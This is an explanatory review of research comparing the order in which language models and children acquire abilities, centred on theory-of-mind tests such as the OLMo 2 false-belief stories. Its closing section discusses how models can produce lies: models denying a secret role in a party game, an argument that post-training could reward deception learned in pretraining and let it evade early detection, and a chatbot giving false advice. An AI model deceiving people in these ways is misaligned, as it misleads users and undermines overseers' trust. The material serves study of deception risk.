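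Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task would rise during training. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity just before it gave a correct answer to get a numerical signature. They then left out one of 26 composites at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar signatures. The mean R² was between .68 and .84, depending on the model, where 1 would mean that the predicted curve had exactly the right shape. The predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average.

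When the researchers used only the simple tasks, the average prediction error grew by about 13 points. So even if developers know when a model acquired each component, they may not know when it will combine them. The method also needs correct answers to compute a signature, so the model must already succeed at the task sometimes. This means the method can reconstruct how an ability developed but can't warn developers of one the model hasn't yet shown.

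Research on the inner workings of models gives a clearer case of one component forming before another that depends on it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the induction head, a part of a model that continues repeated sequences. If a text mentioned "Heinz Wimmer" earlier and "Heinz" appears again, the induction head predicts "Wimmer". It depends on a part in an earlier layer that tracks which word came before each word, and that part forms first. In an analysis of 34 models, every model with more than one layer improved abruptly as its induction heads formed.

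These findings support the part of the developmental analogy that depends on one ability containing another. For example, they make it more likely that models learn to reason about first-order beliefs before second-order ones. But none of the 91 tasks tests reasoning about a character's beliefs or involves deception. The closest tasks test recall of facts from a short passage, such as who received some apples. The study therefore doesn't show how far belief reasoning lags behind grammar in OLMo 2 or the other models tested. It also covers only pretraining, so it can't show whether post-training changes the order.

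### Grammar and the children's order

In an earlier study, *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) compared models with children directly. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, varying only the random starting values and the random order of the text. Every 100 training steps, they ran 96 language tests, most of which check whether the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. All 48 copies ended above chance on 64 of the tests, and they learned these in a similar order, with an average correlation of .74.

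The researchers took the children's order from recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. The children first produced simple sentences, then questions with words such as "what" and "who", and finally relative clauses ("the boy that I saw"). The nearest tests for the models measured subject-verb agreement in each kind of sentence. In 46 of the 48 copies, the three skills appeared in the children's order.

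This is weaker evidence than it looks. Three skills can come in six orders, so a match with the children's order would happen by chance one time in six. The many matching copies show that the models' order is stable, but the copies were so alike that they add little evidence of a link to the children's order.

The models may not have learned the third skill at all. A model can pick the right verb in "The dog near the tree is asleep" by matching it to the nearest noun, but that shortcut gives the wrong answer in "The dog near the trees is asleep". On sentences like the second, the models never scored above chance for relative clauses and barely reached chance for questions. Only for simple sentences is it clear that the models both followed the children's order and learned the underlying rule. A larger GPT-2, trained on far more text, scored above 75% on the sentences where the shortcut fails.

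The models also learned the skills in parallel. Scores on about 95% of the tests began to improve within the first 300 training steps, and the late skills improved more slowly. Evanson and colleagues could not tell whether the slow skills were more complex or just rarer in the training text.

Later work shows that some of this stability holds across very different models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with three designs, two training corpora, and between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. All the models went through the same phases. At first, a model's predictions mostly reflect how common each word is. Later they reflect which word usually follows the previous one, then the previous two, and so on. Word frequency, these short-range patterns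 and similarity of meaning together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions.

So models with different designs share a common order, but it begins differently from a child's. Models first learn how often words occur, because matching those frequencies is the easiest way to improve their predictions. Children's first words are mostly names for people and things, such as "milk", which are more useful to a toddler than much more frequent words like "the" and "of".

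Models match the children's order more closely in school mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite work by Mishra and colleagues in which models acquired mathematical skills in an order that correlated with the human curriculum, even though the training text was in random order.

### Giving a model text in the order children learn words

If children's abilities emerge in order partly because they meet easy language first, giving a model easy text first might make it learn more like a child. Elgaar and Amiri (2026) tested whether the order of the text matters in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*. They cut a large corpus into samples of equal length and scored each based on the typical age at which people learn its words. They trained some models on the samples from the lowest score to the highest, and others on the same samples in random order. The models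 had 14 million to 410 million parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens.

Sorting the training text by age of acquisition did not consistently raise or lower scores on BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests. Two other orderings had scattered effects. Starting with text that used few different verbs improved accuracy on one kind of question by about nine percentage points on average, and ordering by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. All three orderings made training more stable than random order did in the smallest models, but the difference was smaller in larger models.

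Elgaar and Amiri also looked for training phases in how the weights of the 14-million-parameter models changed. They found the same sequence of phases whatever order the text came in, though sorting the text changed how long a model spent in each phase.

This suggests that the order in which models learn abilities comes mainly from the learning process and the overall content of the text. But the experiment is not a fair test of training a model on language in the order a child hears it. Samples with low scores tended to contain computer code and structured data, so the "young" end of the corpus looked nothing like speech to toddlers. The sorting also changed which sources the model saw at each point, and the grammar tests do not cover reasoning about other people.

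### When early abilities come out weaker

The studies described so far concern language and small puzzles. Tests of abilities that children develop before or alongside speech, such as knowing that a hidden object still exists, give different results. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal models, which process images as well as text, on core knowledge, the basic understanding of objects, space, number and other agents that people show very early in life. Some psychologists think this knowledge is innate.

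The researchers wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos, covering 12 abilities. They sorted the abilities by the stages that the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget proposed: sensorimotor (up to about age two), concrete operational (about seven to twelve) and formal operational (after that). They tested 230 models with 11 prompts. The table shows the accuracy of people and of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on eight of the abilities.

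| Ability | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | Sensorimotor | 88% | 53% |
| Objects persist as wholes over time | Sensorimotor | 79% | 63% |
| Changed appearance, same object | Sensorimotor | 91% | 81% |
| Seeing what others see | Concrete operational | 92% | 43% |
| Intuitive physics | Concrete operational | 92% | 59% |
| Seeing what others want | Formal operational | 82% | 85% |
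| Mechanical reasoning | Formal operational | 88% | 78% |
| Using tools | Formal operational | 92% | 97% |

GPT-4o matched or beat people on two of the three late abilities but fell far behind on several earlier ones. Larger models didn't close the gap. On seven of the nine abilities from the first two groups, performance improved significantly less with size than on the late abilities, and larger models were worse at judging what others see. Scores on several early abilities were also only weakly related to scores on late ones, although one would expect them to be closely related if the late abilities grew out of the early ones.

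Li and colleagues conclude that these models lack core knowledge and rely on shortcuts. They tested this by altering 45 questions so that the wording stayed the same but the correct answer was reversed. In one original question, a bridge seems to narrow only because it stretches into the distance. A model that understands the scene should do about equally well on both versions, as people do, but almost no model did. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered versions.

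In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, three members of the team (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) contrast "scaling up" a model with "growing up". They argue that people reason reliably because their complex abilities rest on simple ones acquired earlier, whereas models learn complex abilities without that foundation, so small changes to a problem can cause errors. They propose generating large amounts of artificial training material to teach models core knowledge, and they see nothing in the design of current models that would prevent this learning. They concede that a different kind of mind might reach the same abilities by another route. If so, the missing foundation need not matter, and the proposal depends on evidence that teaching core knowledge makes later abilities more robust.

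### Is the inversion real?

Part of the inversion comes from how the researchers assigned abilities to stages. They define one of the late abilities as seeing what others want, but understanding that people want different things is the first step on Wellman and Liu's scale. Toddlers also use simple tools, such as spoons. If these abilities develop early, GPT-4o's high scores on them fit the children's order.

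The pattern also varies between models. Of the 30 models whose scores Li and colleagues list, seven did better at judging what others see than what others want, some by a wide margin. All 230 models in the study had already finished training, so their scores cannot show which abilities came first.

A more basic objection is that early abilities are hard to turn into test questions. Psychologists can study what a baby knows about hidden objects by watching where it looks, without asking anything. The benchmark shows a model a video in which someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, then asks where the ball is. The model must read the question, recognise the cups and follow their movements before its grasp of hidden objects matters. It may be able to answer a question about what somebody wants using only a familiar scene and general knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge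 these extra demands. They also found that a short explanation of the concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than six points, so some failures cannot be due to missing knowledge.

A text-only test shows how much the format matters. *CogLM* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) has 1,220 multiple-choice questions on ten abilities, also based on Piaget's stages. For hidden objects, a model might read that a cloth covers a ball on a table and have to say whether the ball is still there. GPT-4 scored 96% on such questions after a correction for guessing. It scored lower on most of the late abilities, including 61% on relations between statements and 59% on planning. The other models also tended to do worse at later stages, as people do.

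This doesn't show that models follow the children's order either. The questions about abilities children develop late are much longer, averaging 78 tokens for planning compared with 18 for hidden objects, so they would be harder for almost any reader. GPT-4 also got its highest score, 99%, on deduction, which is one of the late abilities. Wang, Yuan and colleagues also tested people and found that scores rose with age, but their youngest participants were six, too old to show the order in which infants learn. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that a model can learn how people describe hidden objects without being able to keep track of one in a video.

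### Newer models

Newer models still have trouble with images that small children handle easily. *BabyVision* (2026) documents such failures in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model that does well on tests of expert knowledge. It attributes them to the way models convert a picture into something like words, which loses details such as the exact curve of an edge or the fit of a puzzle piece. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 multimodal models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of simple visual task and found that the models did much worse.

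*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison, because it gave models, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, questions that 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 had also answered. Across six kinds of task, from vocabulary to theory of mind, the tasks that children found harder also tended to be harder for the models, especially the larger ones. The main exception was mental rotation (imagining a shape turned around), on which all the models scored close to chance.

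Within each task, the resemblance was much weaker. For instance, children were relatively better at addition, and the models at fractions. On the theory-of-mind questions, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models answered more like the more able children. This comparison is between models of different sizes and doesn't follow any one model through training, so it doesn't show how a single model develops.

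Poor vision cannot explain everything, because models also struggle with some early abilities on written tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, up to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, on written stories with four answer options. The models mostly scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, but they averaged about 60% on a written version of the broccoli experiment, which toddlers pass. On questions about what another person perceives, the median score was about 20%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that models often answered from the wrong point of view.

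Other results in the same benchmark fit the children's order. The models scored about 15 points lower on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which probably hurt them most on questions that require working out a scene step by step. None of these benchmarks includes models released since June 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed.

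### Where the two orders agree

Language models learn abilities in a fairly stable order. It tends to match the children's order where one task contains another, as with sums and multi-step arithmetic or, probably, first-order and second-order belief. It differs for abilities that children learn by looking and moving before they can talk. For example, a model may learn to talk about people's feelings long before it can reliably work out what they see.

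This departure from the children's order matters for predicting deception from child development. If a four-year-old fails an early step on Wellman and Liu's scale, a psychologist can fairly safely assume that the child will fail the later ones too. But a model may fail the broccoli question and still handle hidden emotions well, so failing an early test is poor evidence that it lacks more advanced social skills. Lying is one of those skills only if a model has to work out what its listener believes in order to lie, and none of these studies tested that.

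## When does belief reasoning appear in language models, and how far can it be trusted?

Two 2026 studies tracked belief reasoning through the training of OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training text and many checkpoints. Both used the same 192 short texts, which Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023, patterned on the Maxi story. The two studies found that correct answers about false beliefs appear late in pretraining, and only in the larger models. Even then, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

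### One story in four versions

In one of the stories, David and Marta come home with wine for a party. David stores the wine in the garage, gets himself a drink from the fridge, and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David returns and wants to put out the wine. The text then breaks off mid-sentence, with either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The right continuation is "garage", because David did not see Marta move the wine.

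In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine before he goes out, so the right continuation is "fridge". Two versions of the events and two unfinished sentences give four combinations. The researchers also varied which location the text mentions first and which it mentions last, in case a model favours the more recent one. This gives 16 versions of each of 12 stories.

The model does not have to write an answer. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, took the probabilities it gave to the two locations as the next word and calculated the log-odds:

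log₂ (probability of "garage" ÷ probability of "fridge")

If the model gives "garage" a probability of 30% and "fridge" 10%, the ratio is 3 and the log-odds are about 1.6. If it gives them 5% and 40%, the ratio is one eighth and the log-odds are −3. A positive number means the model gives the original location the higher probability, which is correct when David has a false belief. Zero or a negative number is correct when he has a true belief.

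The true-belief versions are essential because they expose a model that always picks the original location, regardless of what David saw. Such a model would get every false-belief item right but every true-belief item wrong, so it would score 50% overall, the same as guessing.

### Scores at the end of pretraining

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open models from six families on these texts and followed OLMo 2 through its training. The table shows how often OLMo 2 models of four sizes were right at the last pretraining checkpoint. Each percentage is based on 48 items.

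| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The largest model correctly answered 47 of the 48 false-belief items worded with "thinks", but only 17 of the true-belief items with the same wording, in which David watched the wine being moved. Anyone who tested it only on false-belief items with this wording would conclude that it had nearly mastered the task.

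A fairer measure is how much a model's answer changes with what David knows. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model chose the original location in 94% of false-belief items but also in 81% of true-belief items, so David's knowledge shifted its answers by only about 12 percentage points. With "goes to get", the shift was 44 points, although the false-belief score was much lower. The largest model shows the same pattern, shifting 33 points with "thinks" and 58 without it. The two larger models' answers do depend on what David saw, and they depend on it more when the question leaves out "thinks", even though that word gives the models their best false-belief scores.

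Across the 17 models, accuracy on false beliefs rose with model size, while accuracy on true beliefs fell. Young children, by contrast, find true beliefs easier than false ones. Adults who read the same stories did slightly worse on the true-belief versions, but the gap was far smaller than in the models.

### The effect of the word "thinks"

English speakers tend to say that someone "thinks" something when they doubt it or know it to be false. If Marta knew that David had seen her move the wine to the fridge, she would normally say "David knows the wine is in the fridge". A model trained on text can therefore learn that "thinks" often introduces a false belief. Relying on this pattern helps the model answer correctly when David is wrong, but makes it more likely to err when he is right.

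*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 open models with 613 people, each of whom completed one of the texts. The verb "thinks" pushed people towards the original location as well, and the size of the effect in people was near the middle of the range for the models. But people respond far more strongly than the models to what David saw, so the verb misleads them less often.

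To test whether the wording causes the change, Kouwenhoven and colleagues altered the internal activity of the post-trained, 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They ran pairs of texts that differed only in the unfinished sentence and recorded the model's activity at the last word of each. They subtracted the activity for "goes to get" from the activity for "thinks" to get a "think vector," a list of numbers that represents the difference between the two wordings. They then added this vector to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed other texts. For each story, they calculated the vector from the other 11 stories to keep that story's details out of it.

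In the middle layers, adding the vector to a text with "goes to get" had the same effect as writing "thinks". The model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Subtracting it from a text with "thinks" had the opposite effect. However, adding the vector to false-belief texts that already contained "thinks" lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that the addition was redundant and disrupted a model that was already performing near its best.

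In the experiment, the wording changed the answer even when David's knowledge stayed the same. This does not completely isolate the effect of the verb, because the unfinished sentences differ in more than one word, with one describing a state of mind and the other an action. The researchers tested only these two wordings and suggest trying other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

Post-training changed the pattern in the 17 models but did not remove it. Training on instructions raised overall accuracy and partly corrected the weakness on false beliefs with "goes to get". Models trained to reason were more sensitive to the wording than models trained on instructions, but the test may have understated their ability. The researchers measured the probability of the next word immediately after the story, so these models could not write out their reasoning first.

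### How late the ability appears

Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model needed more than ten times as much training text to rise above chance on the belief stories as to pass 80% on the BLiMP grammar tests. The exact ratio is unclear because their figures disagree. They report that the model reached the grammar score after 0.05% of its training text and the belief score after 12.5%, and they describe this as 25 times as long, but those percentages give a ratio of 250. The paper's appendix instead gives 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for belief, a ratio of at least 12. The 0.05% is probably a misprint for 0.5%, because Rivière and colleagues report that the model saw 3.9 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining, and 25 billion is about 0.6% of that.

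Scoring above chance is also weak evidence of belief reasoning. This model's four scores averaged 57% at the end of pretraining, and it correctly predicted where David would go in only two of the 48 cases where he had a false belief. Its belief scores also kept fluctuating, while its grammar scores stayed high once they rose.

Rivière and colleagues compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models, to see what the ability depends on. The largest Pythia model they tested has 12 billion parameters, nearly as many as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but it was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 5 trillion. All the Pythia models stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. A model apparently needs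 both many parameters and a great deal of training text, although the two families were also trained on different collections of text, which may explain some of the gap.

Late in training, the 13-billion-parameter model abruptly became much better at predicting where David would go when his belief was false, and much worse at completing "David thinks" when his belief was true. A stronger general bias towards the original location would produce both changes, so it may explain part of the apparent breakthrough. It can't explain all of it, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that at the end of pretraining the same model was still right on 90% of true-belief items that used "goes to get", which a general bias would have prevented.

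Children also speak in grammatical sentences before they pass the Maxi story, so models and children follow the same order in this respect. However, Rivière and colleagues point out that the models first rose above chance only after being trained on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime.

Developers following the forecast from child development would watch for the checkpoint at which a model begins to pass belief tests, but in these models that checkpoint depends on the tests' wording. At one point in training, the 13-billion-parameter model scored nearly perfectly on false beliefs with "thinks" but barely above chance with "goes to get".

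### The facts of the story come first

To work out what David believes, a reader needs a situation model, a representation of facts such as where the wine is and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested whether language models acquire this before belief reasoning. They used the same texts with new endings, such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" or "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was".

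In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, accuracy rose earlier and reached a higher level on questions about the wine's location than on questions about beliefs, as one would expect if belief reasoning builds on knowing the facts. This supports the idea that simpler abilities appear before the ones that include them.

The model did much worse at tracking the people in the story. It correctly named Marta as the person who moved the wine, but it also tended to name her when asked who had originally put it in the garage, though that was David. A model that always answered "Marta" would get the same result, so the correct answer to the first question is poor evidence that the model tracked who did what. Rewording the questions so that they were nearly identical made no difference.

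The researchers also changed the name in the original unfinished sentence, so that it read "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so the answer is always the fridge. But the model gave the garage a higher probability, and it favored the garage more strongly in the stories where David had a false belief. David's false belief seems to have affected the model's answer about Marta.

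These errors make the model's correct answers about David harder to interpret. If it inferred David's belief from what he saw, it should also get Marta's belief right, since she saw everything. It may instead have learned that when someone moves an object without another person seeing, the text usually mentions the old location next. That pattern would favor the old location when anyone missed the move, whether the question was about David or Marta.

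### How much text alone can teach

Trott and colleagues used their 41 models to ask how much of human belief reasoning a learner could pick up from text. They first checked whether each model's log-odds changed with what the character had seen. In 14 models the change was statistically reliable, and always in the right direction. The other 27 may also be sensitive, because the texts are all variations on 12 stories, and a test on so few can miss a weak effect.

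The best models were right 74.5% of the time and the average was 56.4%, compared with about 82.7% for people. Each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight points, but the best score came from OLMo 2 models with 13 billion parameters, ahead of models more than twice as large.

The researchers then tried to predict people's answers from the models' log-odds. For every model, the prediction improved considerably when they added whether the character in the story had seen the move. This suggests that people relied on more than the patterns these models had also learned from text. By contrast, the models could fully account for the effect of the word "thinks" on people's answers.

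This difference makes sense because the association between "thinks" and mistakes belongs to a single word that appears constantly in training text. What a character has seen is harder to learn from how often words occur together, because it depends on how the events of a particular story fit together. The result does not prove that text is insufficient, since a larger or better-trained model might learn more from the same text. Trott and colleagues left out closed commercial models because the developers do not disclose how they trained them.

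### Small changes that break a correct answer

Tests of earlier models had already raised doubts about whether passing a belief test shows belief reasoning. In 2023 Tomer Ullman altered some standard tests to remove the false belief. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe one of them in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, correctly predicted that the person would expect chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, but the model still predicted a belief in chocolate.

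GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its errors don't show what current models can do. The argument still matters because it concerns what a test can show. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) traces the dispute to a dilemma posed by Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. He argued that either such models have theory of mind, or the tests do not measure it and psychologists should reconsider them. Ullman rejected this choice, arguing that a test can be valid for children and still be a poor test for a model, because the model may have ways of passing that children do not.

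In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish whether a model gives the same answers as people from whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with a test in which researchers put a red dot on an animal's forehead and place the animal in front of a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that passes by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is worthless for animals.

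They also warn that altered tests can mislead in the other direction, because an altered story may require extra reasoning and a model may then fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann describe supporting work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many errors on Ullman's altered tests came from models failing to infer that someone can see into a transparent bag. Models often answered correctly once the text stated this.

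That reply is a good defence of the claim that models can represent beliefs, but a weaker defence of their reliability. In real situations nobody spells out what each person can see, so reliable belief reasoning includes working out what someone has had the chance to learn.

### From a belief to an action

A model may correctly identify what someone believes and still fail to predict what that person will do. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2, a Google model, could track people's beliefs but had difficulty determining which actions would follow. Trott and colleagues cite SimpleToM, a benchmark that Gu and colleagues published in 2024 to expose the same gap between inferring a mental state and using that inference.

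The David stories include a version of this comparison, since "David thinks" tests belief and "David goes to get" tests action. When David was mistaken, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave the right belief in 56% of cases and the right action in 4%. Some of those correct beliefs were probably due to the verb "thinks" alone, because the model also placed the wine in its old location in 31% of cases in which the text used "thinks" but David had watched the move. The results therefore don't establish that the model knew what David believed but could not use it. To show a real gap between belief and action, a test needs true-belief versions of both questions.

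A liar usually wants somebody to do something, such as look in the wrong place. A model that could name a person's belief but not predict the resulting action would therefore have trouble planning such a lie, even if it scored high on belief questions.

### Claims of adult-level performance

Other researchers are much more positive. Hu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of test, including false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann report the objection that many of these tests, or close copies, were probably in GPT-4's training text. On tests that another team wrote from scratch, GPT-4 did well but scored about ten points below people.

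Winnie Street and colleagues make a stronger claim in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, a 2024 preprint published in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience* in 2026. Their tasks go well beyond second-order belief. A sixth-order statement nests six states of mind, as when one person thinks that another wants a third to believe something, and so on. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better than people on sixth-order statements.

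The result is hard to attribute to a single verb, but it is also hard to compare with the David stories because it measures something different. Adults find it difficult to keep six nested states in mind, while a model can refer back to the text. The questions are also true-or-false, so some answers may be easier to guess from how well the statement fits the story. A model could therefore outperform adults on deep nesting and still misjudge whether David saw the wine being moved.

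Games offer a different kind of evidence because the player has to use its view of the opponent. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play 150 rounds of an inspection game. The player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk. A computer program played the employer, who chose whether to inspect, and it adapted to the player's expectations. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players.

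Three other models earned much less than people when they only had to choose a move. They earned much more when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice first, and GPT-4.1 reached the human level. But only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, so the gains are weaker evidence of belief reasoning than they first appear. DeepSeek's model did no better than chance, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Players who switched between working and shirking more often tended to earn more, so some of the gain may have come from being less predictable.

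The second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, gives clearer evidence. GPT-5 played opponents that reasoned at three different depths, adjusted to each, and outperformed people. But people had three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason before answering and had the earlier rounds in its prompt. The study shows that a capable model can respond to how an opponent thinks, at least when the rules are simple and the model gets feedback after every round.

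### Who knows what in recent models

To examine more than models' final answers, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, gave nine models 895 short stories and asked them to list what each character believes, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. In a separate test, the same nine models and GPT-5 had to label beliefs supplied to them, for example as true or false, and as private, shared or public.

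The models recovered the facts of a story more reliably than the beliefs of particular characters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 81% of ordinary questions about the stories correctly, but scored 62 out of 100 on listing the characters' beliefs. The score combines how many of the listed beliefs were right with how many of the expected beliefs the model found. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was away.

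Labelling who has access to a piece of information was one of the models' weakest areas. GPT-5 chose the right label out of three 67% of the time, and the other models ranged from 56% to 75%. But GPT-5 was right 95% of the time when labelling how deeply a belief was nested. This helps reconcile the adult-level scores with the failures, because recent models are much better at tracking layers of belief than at the separate skill of knowing who has learned what.

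There are reasons to be cautious about the exact scores. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference answers after the researchers checked its work against human answers for 21 stories, and GPT-5 judged whether the listed beliefs matched those reference answers. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with a different judge, the listing scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5 at identifying who has access to information. That would be surprising if the label measured only social understanding, so some of the errors may be disagreements about what counts as "shared".

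Still, in tests that have little else in common, models had difficulty working out from what happened who was in a position to know it. This weakness appeared when the OLMo 2 model lost track of what Marta knew, in the transparent bag test, and in models' answers to the CogToM questions about what another person perceives.

Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025, and the newer models may have overcome some of these weaknesses, especially when they can write out their reasoning before answering. The evidence on when belief reasoning appears during training is narrower still, because it comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Much larger models may not show the late and uneven progress seen in OLMo 2, and outside researchers cannot check this unless developers give them access to those models' training checkpoints.

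## How can a model lie fluently without working out what its listener believes?

A swindler writing a letter has to think about what the victim knows and will believe. A language model trained on that letter gets only the finished text. It can learn to write similar letters by predicting the next word, whether or not it represents anything about the victim. If such prediction is enough to produce a convincing lie, models could lie convincingly long before they can reliably answer questions about David and the wine.

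### Lies that people have already written

Training text contains many examples of adults deceiving others. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an open collection of English text that, according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), developers used to train GPT-Neo, GPT-J and other models. Books make up 15% of the collection, court opinions 6%, and film and television subtitles nearly 2%. In such texts, suspects mislead detectives, husbands hide affairs, and judges explain in detail how a fraud worked.

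The collection also includes emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. *Network and Sentiment Analysis of Enron Emails* (2024) reports that the US energy regulator released 619,449 emails from 158 employees in May 2002 as part of its investigation. The emails are an obvious example of text by people who may have been deceiving someone, but they make up only 0.14% of the Pile, and most are presumably ordinary office correspondence. Gao and colleagues included them so that models would learn what email looks like. The idea that they teach models to deceive is inferred from their content, not from a measured effect.

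Suppose a detective novel has told its readers that Mr Harding was in the garden at nine o'clock. The inspector asks where he was, and Harding answers, "In the library, finishing my letters." During pretraining, the model has to predict what follows "In the". Training then adjusts the model slightly so that "library" gets a higher probability next time, which leaves less for "garden", the true answer. Over thousands of scenes like this, the model gets better at predicting what guilty people say. They deny things, claim to have been somewhere ordinary, and add a small detail.

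The novelist chose the library because the inspector couldn't know that it was empty. The novelist had to reason about what the inspector knew to make that choice, but the model can often predict the resulting text from the pattern alone, without repeating that reasoning.

Children hear lies too, but a successful lie sounds like any other statement, so a child seldom learns that she has heard one. The novels and court opinions in a model's training data usually give the truth alongside the lie. A child who denies peeking at a toy also has to make up a lie that suits that toy and the adult she is talking to, whereas the model has already seen a great many complete lies.

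### How a prompt draws the lie out

Once a model has learned these patterns, a prompt that resembles the start of such a scene makes a liar's next line likely, even if the prompt doesn't ask for a lie. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, an essay on the risk of deceitful AI, argues that this happens whenever the prompt resembles text that people usually follow with deceit, on the internet or in fiction. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) cast 38 models as the secret leader of a faction in a party game, and each model denied having that role at least once.

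The same process can help a model keep up a lie. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) use the game of twenty questions to explain how. A person thinks of an object before answering questions about it, but a model can play without choosing one, because its answers only have to fit the earlier ones. If the user asks it to regenerate the final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

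Harding's alibi can work the same way. If the inspector asks whether the library fire was lit, the model only needs an answer consistent with Harding writing letters there. So it might maintain the lie without the skills that children need and find difficult.

Later training could put these patterns to new use. The essay argues that pretraining is unlikely to produce a model that invents deceit by itself, because pretending to be one thing while being another takes more machinery than being it, and pretraining doesn't reward the extra machinery. But if a false answer scores well in post-training, training can draw on deceptive behaviour that the model has already learned from people, which is much quicker than developing it from nothing. According to the essay, a model that had to reinvent deceit would be clumsy at first, and so easier to catch. This argument is theoretical, but it is another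 reason why models might skip the clumsy stage predicted in the forecast.

### Four ways to produce the same false sentence

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, give three reasons why a model's output may look deceptive: its pretraining data included examples, developers rewarded it for such output, or its instructions call for it. None of these requires the model to represent what anyone believes, although some lies do.

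A customer tells a garage's chatbot that her car has gone 3,000 miles since its last oil change and asks whether it needs another. "Yes," the chatbot replies, "you should change the oil every 3,000 miles." The chatbot's prompt includes the manual for her car, which gives the interval as 10,000 miles.

The model may be repeating a common error. Drivers have passed on the 3,000-mile rule for decades, and it appears in far more text than this manual does, so the model may give the familiar figure instead of the correct one.

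The model may be playing the role of a liar. Suppose a garage owner jokingly describes the chatbot in its prompt as a mechanic who never lets a car leave without a bill. In stories, such mechanics usually recommend unnecessary work, so the chatbot may do the same without working out what the customer believes.

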